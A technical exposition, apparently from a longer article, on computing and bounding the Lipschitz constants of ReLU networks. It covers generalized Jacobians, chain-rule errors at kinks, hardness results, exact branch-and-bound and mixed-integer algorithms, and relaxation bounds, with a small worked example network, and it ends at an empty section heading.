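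- A limit of Jacobians can't have a larger norm than the supremum of the norms in the sequence, because a norm is continuous.
- A weighted average can't have a larger norm than the largest of the matrices it averages, by the triangle inequality.

The second step explains why the maximum norm over ∂f(x) is always attained at an extreme point of the set, a matrix that is not an average of two others in the set. Every extreme point is a limit of ordinary Jacobians. In a piecewise-linear network, it is the Jacobian of a piece that touches x. Other matrices in the set may have the same norm, as those with d₁ = 1 and 0 < d₂ < 1 do in the example.

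With several outputs, one has to average whole Jacobian matrices. For example, f(x) = (ReLU(x), ReLU(−x)) has derivative (1, 0) to the right of 0 and (0, −1) to the left. Every weighted average of these two vectors has 1-norm 1, which is the true Lipschitz constant when the output is measured in the 1-norm. Choosing a slope for each output separately would also allow (1, −1), which has 1-norm 2.

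For definable functions, Nazarov and colleagues show that picking any one matrix from ∂f(x) at almost every x leaves the supremum unchanged. This fails for Lipschitz functions in general. Some Lipschitz functions of one variable have the generalized derivative [−1, 1] at every point, so picking 0 everywhere would give a bound of 0, although the Lipschitz constant is 1.

### Closed regions pick up matrices from outside

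The theorem applies to open regions. On the closed interval [−1, 0], ReLU is 0 throughout, so its Lipschitz constant is 0. But the generalized derivative at 0 is [0, 1], so the maximum over the interval is 1. The slope 1 comes from inputs just above 0, which are outside the interval. One-sided directional derivatives cause the same problem if they can be taken in any direction, so the formula of Weng and colleagues, which they state for closed regions, also gives 1 here.

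A value of this kind is still a valid upper bound, but it may not be exact. The gap can be larger than 1. On the closed left triangle of the example network, the constant is 0, but the closed maximum is 2 because the triangle's edges also belong to the top and bottom triangles, whose Jacobians have norm 2. The closed maximum is the constant on a slightly larger open region. For example, ReLU has constant 1 on (−1, ε) for every positive ε. Jordan and Dimakis accordingly state the result of their algorithm for an open neighbourhood of a polytope.

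If the closed region has an interior, taking the supremum over the interior alone gives the region's exact constant, since the boundary doesn't affect it. Alternatively, one can keep the boundary points but admit only directions that lead into the region. The proof with one-sided derivatives uses only these directions, so this version is exact on every convex region, including those with no interior. At the point 0 of [−1, 0], the only such direction is −1, and the one-sided derivative in that direction is 0.

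Weng and colleagues' fast bounding method first computes guaranteed lower and upper limits on each neuron's input. It treats a neuron as always off when the upper limit is at most 0, so a neuron whose input reaches 0 but never exceeds it contributes no slope.

### Where the chain rule goes wrong

Deep-learning software applies the chain rule layer by layer (backpropagation) instead of computing limits of Jacobians, and it uses a fixed number for the slope of ReLU at 0. PyTorch and TensorFlow use 0. That number is in [0, 1], but the resulting matrix may not be in ∂f(x).

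Jordan and Dimakis give a short example. The identity function can be written as

x = 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

The network f(x) = 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals x, so its derivative is 1 everywhere. At x = 0 both neurons receive 0. If their slopes there are a and b, each between 0 and 1, the chain rule gives 2 − a − b, which can be anything from 0 to 2. PyTorch sets both slopes to 0 and returns 2. Away from 0 exactly one neuron is on, so a + b is always 1. At 0 the chain rule allows combinations, such as both neurons off, that no nearby input produces.

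The chain rule for generalized gradients has the same limitation. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework* notes that the set the rule produces for a composed function contains the true generalized gradient but may be larger.

Automatic differentiation gives the correct Jacobian at almost every input, so the supremum of the Jacobian norms it returns over the whole region is a valid upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. This bound can be too large because automatic differentiation can be wrong at the remaining inputs. Nazarov and colleagues point out that it can return non-zero vectors even for a function that is zero everywhere. One such function is ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) − x, for which the convention ReLU′(0) = 0 gives a derivative of −1 at 0.

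Lower bounds are less safe, because the Jacobian computed at a kink can have a norm larger than the Lipschitz constant. The largest Jacobian norm in a sample of inputs is normally a lower bound on the constant, but for the identity above, whose constant is 1, it comes out as 2 if the sample includes x = 0. Inputs drawn at random from a continuous distribution avoid kinks with probability 1, but hand-picked inputs may land on them. For example, in a network without biases, a black image with every pixel equal to 0 puts every neuron on its kink.

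### General position

Jordan and Dimakis identify a condition, general position, that rules out these failures. Each neuron has a set of network inputs at which it receives 0. A network with d inputs is in general position if, for every choice of k neurons, their sets intersect only in finitely many polytopes of dimension d − k. With two inputs, each neuron's set consists of line segments or rays, the sets of two neurons cross only at isolated points, and no three sets share a point.

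The example network meets the condition. Its three lines are x₁ + x₂ = 0, x₁ = x₂ and x₁ = 2, which cross in pairs at (0, 0), (2, −2) and (2, 2). The identity network does not, because it has one input and two neurons that both switch at 0.

If a network is in general position and k of its neurons receive 0 at a point, then exactly 2ᵏ pieces meet there, one for each way of turning those neurons on or off. The proof adds the neurons one at a time, starting with the earliest layers, and shows that each new neuron's boundary cuts every piece at the point in two. The chain rule therefore gives the true Jacobian of a neighbouring piece for any choice of slopes 0 or 1 at the kink, including PyTorch's choice of 0.

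If the slopes may take any value between 0 and 1, Jordan and Dimakis state that the chain rule yields exactly the generalized Jacobian. That is slightly too strong for networks with more than one hidden layer. Consider

f(x) = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂ − 2 ReLU(x₁)),

which is in general position. With slopes d₁ and d₂ at the origin, the chain rule gives the gradient (d₁ − 2d₁d₂, d₂). The four neighbouring pieces have gradients (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 1), so the generalized gradient contains (1/2, 1/2), the average of the second and third. The chain rule can't produce it, because d₂ = 1/2 makes the first entry 0 for every d₁. What their argument does establish is that every result of the chain rule lies in the generalized Jacobian and that the two sets have the same extreme points. Since the largest norm sits at an extreme point, the maximum over chain-rule results equals the Lipschitz constant,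 and their exact mixed-integer algorithm needs nothing more.

For any fixed architecture, almost every ReLU network is in general position, meaning that the exceptions have measure zero in the space of weights and biases. The proof again adds one neuron at a time. Changing the new neuron's bias moves the set of inputs at which it receives 0, and only exceptional bias values make that set contain an intersection of the earlier neurons' sets.

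A small change in a bias can also change the Lipschitz constant abruptly. If ReLU(−x) in the identity network is replaced by ReLU(−x − 0.01), both neurons are off between −0.01 and 0, and the network equals 2x there. The slope of 2, which was an artefact of the chain rule in the original network, is the true slope on this interval. Any such shift, however small, raises the constant on [−1, 1] from 1 to 2.

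A guarantee for "almost every" network may not apply when the network's design forces many neurons to receive 0 at the same input. Without biases, every first-layer neuron receives 0 at the origin, so a network with more first-layer neurons than inputs is never in general position.

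## How is a piecewise-linear network handled piece by piece?

A ReLU network is affine on each of finitely many convex polyhedra. Its local Lipschitz constant is the largest operator norm among the Jacobians of the polyhedra whose interiors intersect the region. One can therefore compute the constant exactly by listing these polyhedra, as with the four triangles of the example network. Larger networks have far too many polyhedra to list, so exact algorithms have to rule out most of them without examining each one.

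### An activation pattern fixes a polyhedron and a matrix

Choose an activation pattern and follow the input through the network.

- The neurons of the first layer receive W₁x + b₁, which is affine in x. Each neuron that should be on requires its entry to be at least 0, and each neuron that should be off requires it to be at most 0. Every such requirement is a linear inequality, so the inputs that meet it form a half-space.
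- Where all these inequalities hold, the ReLUs do nothing more than multiply by D₁, the diagonal matrix of the neurons' slopes (1 for on, 0 for off). The layer's output, D₁(W₁x + b₁), is again affine in x.
- The neurons of the second layer therefore receive an affine function of x as well, and their states add further linear inequalities. The same argument works for every later layer.

The inputs with the chosen pattern thus satisfy one linear inequality per neuron. They form a convex polyhedron, and on it the network has the constant Jacobian

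J = Wₙ Dₙ₋₁ Wₙ₋₁ ⋯ D₁ W₁.

The biases affect where the polyhedron lies, but they don't appear in J.

With one hidden layer, each neuron switches along a hyperplane, which is a line when there are two inputs. In deeper layers this boundary can bend. In the network ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂ − 2 ReLU(x₁)), the neuron in the second layer switches along the line x₂ = 0 where x₁ is negative and along x₂ = 2x₁ where x₁ is positive. The pieces are still convex, because the bend lies on the line x₁ = 0, where the first neuron switches.

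Many patterns never occur. In the example network, the third neuron cannot be on while the other two are off, because that would require x₁ ≥ 2 together with x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0, and adding the last two inequalities gives x₁ ≤ 0. Other patterns may occur only on a flat set, such as a single point. From here on, a piece is a polyhedron with a nonempty interior.

### Why the largest norm among the pieces is the constant

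Let X be a convex region with an interior. The pieces whose interior meets the interior of X are enough to cover the interior of X. Polyhedra without an interior cannot fill even a small ball, so every point in the interior of X has points of the kept pieces arbitrarily close to it. Because there are finitely many pieces and each includes its boundary, the point itself belongs to one of them.

Take two points x and y in the interior of X and, as in the earlier proof for convex cells, cut the segment between them wherever it passes from one piece to the next. If the i-th stretch takes up a share λᵢ of the segment's length and lies in a piece with Jacobian Jᵢ, the output changes by λᵢ Jᵢ(y − x) along it. (On a boundary, the matrix of either neighbouring piece will do.) Adding up the stretches gives

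f(y) − f(x) = (λ₁J₁ + … + λₖJₖ)(y − x).

The shares add up to 1, so the matrix in brackets is a weighted average of Jacobians. Its norm is therefore at most the largest norm among those Jacobians. By continuity, the bound also holds for points on the boundary of X.

Conversely, inside X and a kept piece, a short step in the direction that the piece's Jacobian stretches most changes the output by the Jacobian's norm times the length of the step. The constant is therefore the largest norm among the kept pieces. Some pair of points always attains it, whereas a smooth function may have no such pair.

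*ExLipBaB* derives this result from the generalized Jacobian, for every continuous piecewise-linear function and all input and output p-norms. The proof by cutting the segment does not require the generalized Jacobian or Rademacher's theorem.

In the example network, the segment from (−0.5, 0.25) to (0.5, 0.25) has a quarter of its length in the left triangle, half in the top triangle and a quarter in the right triangle. The average of the three Jacobians, weighted by these fractions, has rows (0.5, 1) and (1, 0.5). Multiplying it by the input difference (1, 0) gives (0.5, 1), which is the difference between the outputs (0, 0) and (0.5, 1). The average has ∞→∞ norm 1.5, less than the largest norm, 2, because the segment passes through a triangle where the network is flat.

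The condition on interiors matters at the edge of the region. The third neuron of the example network switches on at x₁ = 2. The box with 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 2 and −1 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1 touches the pieces beyond that line but doesn't enter their interiors, so its constant is 2. Extending the box to x₁ = 2.1 raises the constant to 4.

### The example network over the whole plane

On the box [−1, 1]², the third neuron is off, and the Jacobians on the four triangles have norms 2, 2, 2 and 0. Over the whole plane, the line x₁ = 2 splits each of the first three pieces in two.

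| Piece with the third neuron on | Other neurons that are on | Rows of the Jacobian | ∞→∞ norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ > 2, x₂ between −x₁ and x₁ | first and second | (2, 2) and (2, 0) | 4 |
| x₁ > 2, x₂ above x₁ | first | (3, 1) and (1, 1) | 4 |
| x₁ > 2, x₂ below −x₁ | second | (1, 1) and (1, −1) | 2 |

The global constant is therefore 4, twice the local constant on the box.

The Jacobian of a piece also gives a pair of points that attains its norm. For the ∞→∞ norm, we take the row with the largest absolute sum and move each input by the same amount in the direction of the sign of its entry in that row. In the top triangle both rows are (1, 1), so we increase both inputs. The points (0, 0.5) and (0.1, 0.6) both lie in that triangle, and their outputs are (0.5, 0.5) and (0.7, 0.7). An input change of 0.1 therefore produces an output change of 0.2, a ratio of 2.

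A small region may need no search because it lies entirely in one piece. If x₁ is within 0.1 of 0.5 and x₂ is within 0.1 of 0.25, then x₁ + x₂ is at least 0.55, x₁ − x₂ is at least 0.05 and x₁ is at most 0.6. All these points lie in the same piece, so the constant is the norm of a single matrix.

### How fast the number of pieces grows

With one hidden layer, the boundaries of n neurons are n hyperplanes. In d dimensions they cut the space into at most

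C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

pieces, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the n neurons. For the example network this is 1 + 3 + 3 = 7, and all seven occur. Twenty neurons give at most 211 pieces with two inputs, 616,666 with ten inputs, and all 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 patterns with twenty inputs or more.

Each further layer can cut the existing pieces again. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that uses this to list the pieces layer by layer. On each piece of the network so far, the inputs to the next layer's neurons are affine functions of the network's input, so the neurons' boundaries are hyperplanes there. The algorithm lists the cells that these hyperplanes form and keeps a cell if its overlap with the current piece has a nonempty interior. A linear program, which maximizes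 a linear function under linear inequalities, can check this by finding the largest t such that some point satisfies every inequality with at least t to spare. The overlap has a nonempty interior exactly when t can be positive.

For a network with d inputs and k hidden layers of n neurons each, both the number of pieces and the running time grow roughly like n to the power kd. That is manageable for two or three inputs, but not for images. One of the digit classifiers that Jordan and Dimakis study has 784 inputs and only 60 hidden neurons, which allow 2⁶⁰ activation patterns, about 1.2 × 10¹⁸. A computer that checked a billion patterns per second would take more than 36 years to check them all.

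Depth alone can also produce many pieces. The function g(x) = ReLU(2x) − 2 ReLU(2x − 1) rises from 0 to 1 on the first half of [0, 1] and falls back to 0 on the second half. Composing g with itself gives a function with two peaks and four pieces on [0, 1]. Composing ten copies takes 20 neurons and gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 pieces on the same interval.

### Is there a shortcut?

Virmaux and Scaman proved in 2018 that finding the steepest piece is NP-hard for the 2-norm, even for networks with one hidden layer, and Froese and colleagues extend the result to every p-norm. An algorithm that skips the list and searches for the steepest piece directly is therefore unlikely to be fast on every network.

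The difficulty is already present in a very simple class of networks. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026), in *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify*, consider

f(x) = ReLU(a₁·x) + … + ReLU(aₙ·x),

with no biases and every output weight equal to 1. On each piece, the gradient is the sum of the vectors aᵣ whose neurons are on. The global constant for the 2-norm is the length of the longest vector that one can make by adding up some of the aᵣ. (The longest sum is always the gradient of an actual piece, since the neurons in it are exactly those that are on at the point given by the sum itself.) With the first-layer weights of the example network, (1, 1), (1, −1) and (1, 0), the best choice is to add all three, which gives (3, 0) and a constant of 3. With n vectors there are 2ⁿ choices, and Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana prove that deciding whether some choice reaches a given length is NP-complete.

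Computing the Lipschitz constant of such a function requires finding its largest slope. The function is convex, which makes it easy to minimize but doesn't make the largest slope easy to find.

The number of sums needed depends on the norm used to measure the input change. For the 1-norm, the gradient's size is its largest absolute entry. One can then treat each of the d entries separately and add up either all the positive contributions to it or all the negative ones, which takes 2d sums. For the ∞-norm, the gradient's size is the sum of its absolute entries, and one needs a sum for each of the 2ᵈ possible sign combinations, which is practical when d is small. Froese and colleagues prove both kinds of result for input-convex ReLU networks, in which all weights after the first layer are non-negative. *Parameterized Complexity of Lₚ-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks* (2026)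 notes that both problems are NP-hard without this restriction on the weights' signs.

The list of pieces has polynomial length for any fixed number of inputs d, but the exponent grows with d. Froese and colleagues show that an exponent proportional to d is unavoidable for general ReLU networks under the exponential time hypothesis, a widely believed conjecture that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in sub-exponential time. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula whose clauses have three terms each. For the convex networks above and the 2-norm, Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana obtain nearly the same bound, with an exponent of order d/log d.

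### Approximation is hard too

Jordan and Dimakis show that even approximating the constant is hard in general for the 1-norm and the ∞-norm. If the exponential time hypothesis holds, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the constant of a ReLU network with d inputs within a factor of d^(1−c), for any c > 0. When c is small, this factor is almost proportional to d.

The proof encodes the maximum independent set problem, which is famously hard, as a Lipschitz constant. The problem is to find the size of a graph's largest independent set, meaning a set of vertices no two of which share an edge. The construction below is for the ∞-norm.

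1. Give the network one input xᵢ for every vertex i, where a value near 1 means "in the set" and a value near −1 means "not in the set". Two ReLU neurons clip each input to the range from −1 to 1. Write ψ(xᵢ) for the clipped value.
2. Give each vertex a neuron in the second hidden layer. If the vertex has m neighbours, its neuron receives ψ(xᵢ), minus the clipped values of the m neighbours, minus m + 1 − ε, for a small ε.
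3. The m + 1 clipped terms are each at most 1, so the neuron is on only if all of them exceed 1 − ε. The vertex's own input must then be close to 1 and all its neighbours' inputs close to −1. Two adjacent vertices can't both meet this condition, so the vertices whose neurons are on always form an independent set.
4. Divide the output of each such neuron by m + 1, and add up the results to get the network's output. A neuron that is on contributes at most m + 1 non-zero entries to the gradient, each of size 1/(m + 1), so its contribution has 1-norm at most 1.
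5. The contributions never cancel. An input near 1 can only receive a positive contribution, from its own vertex's neuron, and an input near −1 can only receive negative ones, from its neighbours' neurons.

The largest 1-norm of the gradient is therefore the size of the largest independent set. By duality, it is also the network's Lipschitz constant when the input change is measured in the ∞-norm. For example, in a path of three vertices with ε = 0.2 and inputs 0.97, −0.97 and 0.97, the neurons of the two end vertices each receive 0.97 + 0.97 − 1.8 = 0.14 and are on, while the middle one is off. The gradient is (1/2, −1, 1/2). Its 1-norm is 2, which is the size of the largest independent set, made up of the two end vertices.

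Approximating the Lipschitz constant is therefore at least as hard as approximating the maximum independent set equally well, which is known to be hard. For the 1-norm, Jordan and Dimakis add one more input that feeds every vertex's neuron, so that one entry of the gradient counts the neurons that are on.

Their paper also describes d as the encoding size of the network, which overstates the result. The construction uses three neurons per input, so the factor is nearly linear in the number of neurons as well. But for a dense graph, the number of weights grows with the square of the number of vertices, so the factor is only about the square root of the number of weights.

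Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network with two hidden layers within any finite factor. This follows from a construction by Froese and colleagues, which starts from a graph whose vertices have k colours and tests whether it contains a clique of k vertices, one of each colour, that all share edges with one another. Each of the network's k inputs selects a vertex of one colour. The output is a sum of narrow spikes, one kind for valid vertices and another for pairs of vertices that share an edge. It reaches k + k(k − 1)/2 if such a clique exists and stays at least 1 below that value otherwise. Subtracting k + k(k − 1)/2 − 1 from the output and applying one more ReLU gives a network that is 0 everywhere if there is no clique, so its Lipschitz constant is positive only if a clique exists. An algorithm that approximated the constant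 within any finite factor would therefore have to determine whether the graph contains such a clique.

*APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (2026) proves that even for deep ReLU networks with one input and one output, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the Lipschitz constant within a factor below 22/21 unless P = NP.

These are all worst-case results about specially built networks. A trained network on a small region may be much easier. The exact algorithms below rely on that, though all of them can take exponential time.

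### LipMIP: the forward and backward pass as one program

Jordan and Dimakis's algorithm LipMIP turns the search for the steepest piece into a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem with a linear objective and linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Mature general-purpose solvers exist for such programs. Other researchers had already encoded a ReLU network's forward pass, which computes its output, as a mixed-integer program to verify robustness. LipMIP also encodes the backward pass, which computes the gradient.

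Three operators are enough to express both passes:

- The affine operator maps z to Wz + b. It is already a linear constraint.
- The conditional operator returns a whole number a that records a neuron's state: 1 if its input z is positive, 0 if z is negative, and either value if z is 0.
- The switch operator multiplies a number by a, and so either passes it on or replaces it with 0.

A ReLU can be written as ReLU(z) = z·a, where a conditional sets a to 1 if z is positive and 0 otherwise, and a switch multiplies z by a. At each layer, the backward pass uses a switch with the same a as the forward pass to pass or block the gradient. Because the two passes share these variables, the program can't combine neuron states that no input produces. The absolute values in the 1-norm and the maximum in the ∞-norm can also be written with ReLUs, since |t| = ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t) and max(s, t) = s + ReLU(t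 − s).

A product of two variables isn't linear, but it becomes so when one of them can only be 0 or 1 and the other has known limits. Suppose that l ≤ z ≤ u, with l negative and u positive. The constraints

l(1 − a) ≤ z ≤ u·a

force a = 1 when z is positive and a = 0 when z is negative. The four inequalities

z − u(1 − a) ≤ y ≤ z − l(1 − a) and l·a ≤ y ≤ u·a

force y = z when a = 1 and y = 0 when a = 0, so y is the product. Cheap interval methods supply the limits l and u before the solver starts. The appendix of Jordan and Dimakis's paper prints different inequalities for the conditional operator, and these appear to be misprints. With l = −3 and u = 1 they rule out z = −2 altogether, whichever value a takes.

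For the first output of the example network on the box [−1, 1]², the constraints are

−2(1 − a₁) ≤ x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2a₁ and −2(1 − a₂) ≤ x₁ − x₂ ≤ 2a₂,

and a₃ is fixed at 0, because x₁ − 2 is never positive there. The gradient of y₁ is (a₁ − a₂, a₁ + a₂), and the solver maximizes its 1-norm. The result is 2, which it reaches for every combination except a₁ = a₂ = 0.

For a network f with several outputs, LipMIP adds a vector c of dual norm at most 1 and maximizes the gradient norm of c·f over the input and c together. This works only if linear inequalities, possibly with some integer variables, can describe the set of allowed c exactly. The 1-norm and the ∞-norm meet this condition, but the 2-norm doesn't, because its unit ball is round.

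A mixed-integer solver uses branch and bound, which splits a problem into cases, bounds each one, and drops those that cannot contain the maximum. The solver first lets the variables a take any value between 0 and 1, which gives a linear program whose maximum is an upper bound. It then picks a variable with a fractional value and treats a = 0 and a = 1 as separate cases. If the solver stops early, its current upper bound is still a valid bound on the Lipschitz constant.

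### LipBaB: splitting on undecided neurons

*LipBaB* (Bhowmick, D'Souza and Raghavan, 2021) applies branch and bound directly to the pieces, without a mixed-integer solver. It keeps a list of sub-problems, each consisting of a polyhedron of inputs and a partly decided activation pattern.

1. Compute lower and upper limits on every neuron's input over the region. Mark a neuron as on if both limits are positive, off if both are negative, and undecided otherwise.
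2. Bound the constant from above. Interval arithmetic multiplies out the Jacobian with the slope of each undecided neuron replaced by the whole interval from 0 to 1.
3. Take the sub-problem with the largest upper bound, and choose an undecided neuron in the earliest layer that has one. All earlier neurons are decided, so this neuron's input is an affine function of x, and the hyperplane where it equals 0 cuts the polyhedron in two.
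4. Use linear programs to check that both parts contain inputs, and to find other neurons that the new inequality happens to decide. Compute a new upper bound for each part.
5. If a sub-problem has no undecided neuron left, it is a single piece and its norm is exact. The largest such norm so far is a lower bound on the constant.
6. Stop when the largest upper bound equals the lower bound, or when the two are within a chosen factor of each other.

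On the box [−1, 1]², the first and second neurons of the example network start undecided. If their slopes are d₁ and d₂, the first row of the Jacobian is (d₁ − d₂, d₁ + d₂). Interval arithmetic bounds the two entries separately, by 1 and 2 in absolute value, and adds these bounds to get 3. No pair of slopes reaches both bounds at once, so 3 is too large, and the algorithm has to split.

| Sub-problem | Undecided neurons | Upper bound |
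|---|---|---|
| Whole box | first and second | 3 |
| First neuron off | second | 2 |
| First neuron on | second | 3 |
| First neuron on, second off | none | 2 (exact) |
| First and second neurons on | none | 2 (exact) |

After two splits the lower bound is 2 and no remaining upper bound exceeds it, so the algorithm stops. It never splits the half of the box where the first neuron is off, even though that half contains two pieces. For larger networks, most of the computation saved comes from leaving large parts of the region unsplit in this way.

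The search always ends, because every split decides at least one more neuron. The upper bounds never increase, since narrowing the inputs to an interval computation can't widen its result. Every split produces two parts that both contain inputs, so a region with p pieces leads to at most 2p − 1 sub-problems. For the example's box that limit is 7, and the run above needed 5. The same search computes the global constant if every neuron starts as undecided and the input has no limits.

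Bhowmick and colleagues present LipBaB as exact for any p-norm, which is true in principle because the algorithm needs only the norms of individual matrices. But matrix p-norms are easy to compute only for p = 1, 2 and ∞, so in practice LipBaB's gain over LipMIP is that it also handles the 2-norm.

LipBaB's half-spaces exclude their boundaries, where the kinks lie, so a sub-problem without undecided neurons contains only points where the Jacobian exists. LipMIP allows a neuron to be either on or off at a kink and therefore needs the network to be in general position. For the network 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which computes the identity, LipMIP may treat both neurons as off at x = 0 and return 2 instead of 1. LipBaB discards that case because x would have to be both negative and positive.

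In practice this advantage depends on the solver. Bhowmick and colleagues use one that tolerates constraint violations of up to 10⁻⁷, and they warn that in rare cases it may accept a pattern that no input produces. The reported value is then still a valid upper bound, but it can be larger than the true constant.

### ExLipBaB: other piecewise-linear layers

LipMIP and LipBaB are limited to ReLU networks. *ExLipBaB* extends the LipBaB approach to any layer that is continuous and piecewise linear, and allows different p-norms for the input and the output. Such a layer comes with its own list of polyhedra and one affine function for each. For leaky ReLU, which has a small positive slope for negative inputs instead of 0, the only change is in the entries of the diagonal matrices D. Other layers need matrices that are not diagonal:

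- GroupSort divides the neurons into groups and sorts the values within each group. Once the order of the values is fixed, sorting is a permutation, so the matrix has a single 1 in every row and column. A group of γ values has γ! possible orders: 2 for a pair and 120 for a group of five.
- MaxPool returns the largest value in a group. Its matrix picks out one entry, and there is one polyhedron for each entry that may be the largest.

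For these layers, the extended algorithm splits a sub-problem directly into the layer's cases, so one split can produce more than two parts. One could instead rewrite the layers with ReLUs, for example with max(s, t) = s + ReLU(t − s), and apply the older algorithms, but according to *ExLipBaB*, the larger network would sharply increase the computation required.

*ExLipBaB* returns both a lower and an upper bound, and the true constant lies between them even if the run stops early. In LipBaB, the lower bound stays at 0 until the search reaches its first single piece. *ExLipBaB* starts from a better value by computing the Jacobian's norm at sample points. In a test on a small ReLU network, this greatly reduced the number of sub-problems in memory but not the number of steps, because the algorithm always splits the sub-problem with the largest upper bound. Until the algorithm finishes, that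 bound is above the true constant, so no valid lower bound can exclude the sub-problem. A good lower bound removes only sub-problems that the algorithm would never have split.

The feasibility test printed in *ExLipBaB* uses half-spaces that include their boundaries, unlike LipBaB's. Taken literally, the test would accept a piece that only touches the region. On the box with 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 2 and −1 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1, it would include the pieces beyond x₁ = 2, and the result for the example network would be 4 instead of 2. The upper bound would still be valid, but the lower bound would not. Requiring some positive slack in every inequality, as in the linear program of Froese and colleagues, avoids the problem.

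The new algorithm reproduces the constants that Bhowmick and colleagues published for four ReLU networks to more than ten decimal places. However, it is still limited by the exponential growth. Two of its runs for global constants, each on a network with fewer than 50 hidden neurons, had not finished after 12 and 24 hours respectively.

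## How can the Jacobian be bounded without visiting every piece?

Exact algorithms become too slow as networks grow, so for larger networks one computes an upper bound instead. Most methods do this with a relaxation, replacing the set of Jacobians that occur in the region with a larger but simpler set and maximizing the norm over it. The resulting bound is valid because the larger set contains every true Jacobian, but it is too large when the maximum falls on a matrix that no input in the region produces.

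### The layer-product bound

The simplest bound needs only the weight matrices. On every piece the Jacobian is J = Wₙ Dₙ₋₁ ⋯ D₁ W₁, and the norm of a product is at most the product of the norms. Each D is diagonal with entries between 0 and 1, so it can't lengthen a vector in any p-norm, and its own norm is at most 1. Hence

‖J‖ ≤ ‖Wₙ‖ · ‖Wₙ₋₁‖ · … · ‖W₁‖.

If an activation can have slopes up to C, the bound gains a factor of C for each hidden layer. In the example network, W₁ has ∞→∞ norm 2 and W₂ has norm 4, so the bound is 8. The exact Lipschitz constant on the box [−1, 1]² is 2.

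A factor of 2 in this gap arises because the bound doesn't depend on the region. The third neuron is off throughout the box. Without that neuron, W₂ has rows (1, −1) and (1, 1) and norm 2, and the product falls to 4.

The other factor of 2 arises because the product can be reached only if the worst directions of successive layers line up, and here they don't. For the first output to change by 4 per unit of input change, the inputs of the first two neurons would have to change by 2 and −2. When the network's input moves by v, those two neuron inputs change by v₁ + v₂ and v₁ − v₂. If neither entry of v exceeds 1 in absolute value, the sum can reach 2 only at v = (1, 1), where the difference is 0.

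Such a mismatch can occur between any two neighbouring layers, and the factors multiply. If each mismatch loosened the bound by a factor of 2, the nine mismatches in a network with ten weight matrices would make it 2⁹ = 512 times too large. Weng and colleagues found that for deep networks the robustness guarantees derived from this product are close to zero. However, the product requires only one matrix norm per layer, and the bound holds at every input.

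### Bounding the Jacobian entry by entry

A tighter bound uses the region to determine as many slopes as possible. Several methods for ReLU networks use the following procedure, and LipBaB also applies it to its sub-problems.

1. Compute pre-activation bounds, which are guaranteed lower and upper limits on each neuron's input over the region.
2. Fix the slopes of the decided neurons at 0 or 1, and let the slope of every undecided neuron range over [0, 1].
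3. Bound each entry of the Jacobian from below and above over all these slopes.
4. Put the largest absolute value that each entry can take into a matrix M, and compute ‖M‖ₚ→q.

The last step is sound for every pair of norms. Suppose that |Jᵢₖ| ≤ Mᵢₖ for all entries. Take any v with ‖v‖ₚ = 1 and write |v| for the vector of its absolute values. Then

|(Jv)ᵢ| ≤ Σₖ |Jᵢₖ| |vₖ| ≤ Σₖ Mᵢₖ |vₖ| = (M|v|)ᵢ.

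A q-norm depends only on the absolute values of a vector's entries and doesn't decrease when they increase. So ‖Jv‖_q ≤ ‖M|v|‖_q, which is at most ‖M‖ₚ→q because |v|, like v, has p-norm 1.

On the example's box, the third slope is 0, while the other two, d₁ and d₂, range over [0, 1]. The Jacobian has rows (d₁ − d₂, d₁ + d₂) and (d₁ + d₂, d₁ − d₂). So M has rows (1, 2) and (2, 1), and the bound is 3, as in LipBaB's first step.

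The first row shows why the bound exceeds 2. As d₁ and d₂ vary, the row fills a tilted square with corners (0, 0), (1, 1), (0, 2) and (−1, 1). In that square, the absolute values of the two entries add up to at most 2. Entrywise bounds replace the square with the upright box around it, which has a corner at (1, 2), where the absolute values add up to 3. The row could reach that corner only if d₁ were 3/2, which is outside its range.

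A larger region leaves the slopes of more neurons undetermined. Over the whole plane, the third slope can also vary, so the entries of the first row can reach 3 and 2, and the bound rises to 5. This is still closer to the exact global constant of 4 than the layer-product bound is.

How much step 4 loses depends on the norm. The ∞→∞ and 1→1 norms are sums of absolute values, so M loses nothing if the entries are known exactly. The 2-norm also depends on signs. The matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) has 2-norm 1.41, but replacing −1 by 1 raises it to 2. The ∞→1 norm does become easier to compute, because for a matrix without negative entries it is the sum of all entries and needs no search over signs.

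### Settling more neurons in advance

The recipe works best when few neurons are undecided, which requires tight pre-activation bounds. Interval arithmetic is the fastest way to compute such bounds. If a layer's inputs lie within r of a centre c, entry by entry, then its pre-activations lie within |W|r of Wc + b, where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights.

After the first layer, intervals don't capture which values can occur together. The second output of the example is h₁ + h₂. Each hidden value lies between 0 and 2, so interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 4 for the sum, although the true maximum on the box is 2.

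Weng and colleagues keep part of the link to the input by enclosing each undecided ReLU between two parallel lines. If its input t lies between l < 0 and u > 0, then

u·t/(u − l) ≤ ReLU(t) ≤ u·(t − l)/(u − l).

For both undecided neurons of the example, whose inputs lie between −2 and 2, the upper line is t/2 + 1. Adding the two gives h₁ + h₂ ≤ x₁ + 2, which is at most 3. If another neuron received h₁ + h₂ − 3.5, interval arithmetic would give an upper limit of 0.5 and leave it undecided, but the linear bound gives an upper limit of −0.5, so the neuron is always off. In deeper networks, linear bound propagation substitutes such lines backwards, layer by layer, until the bound depends only on the network's input.

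### Fast-Lip and RecurJac

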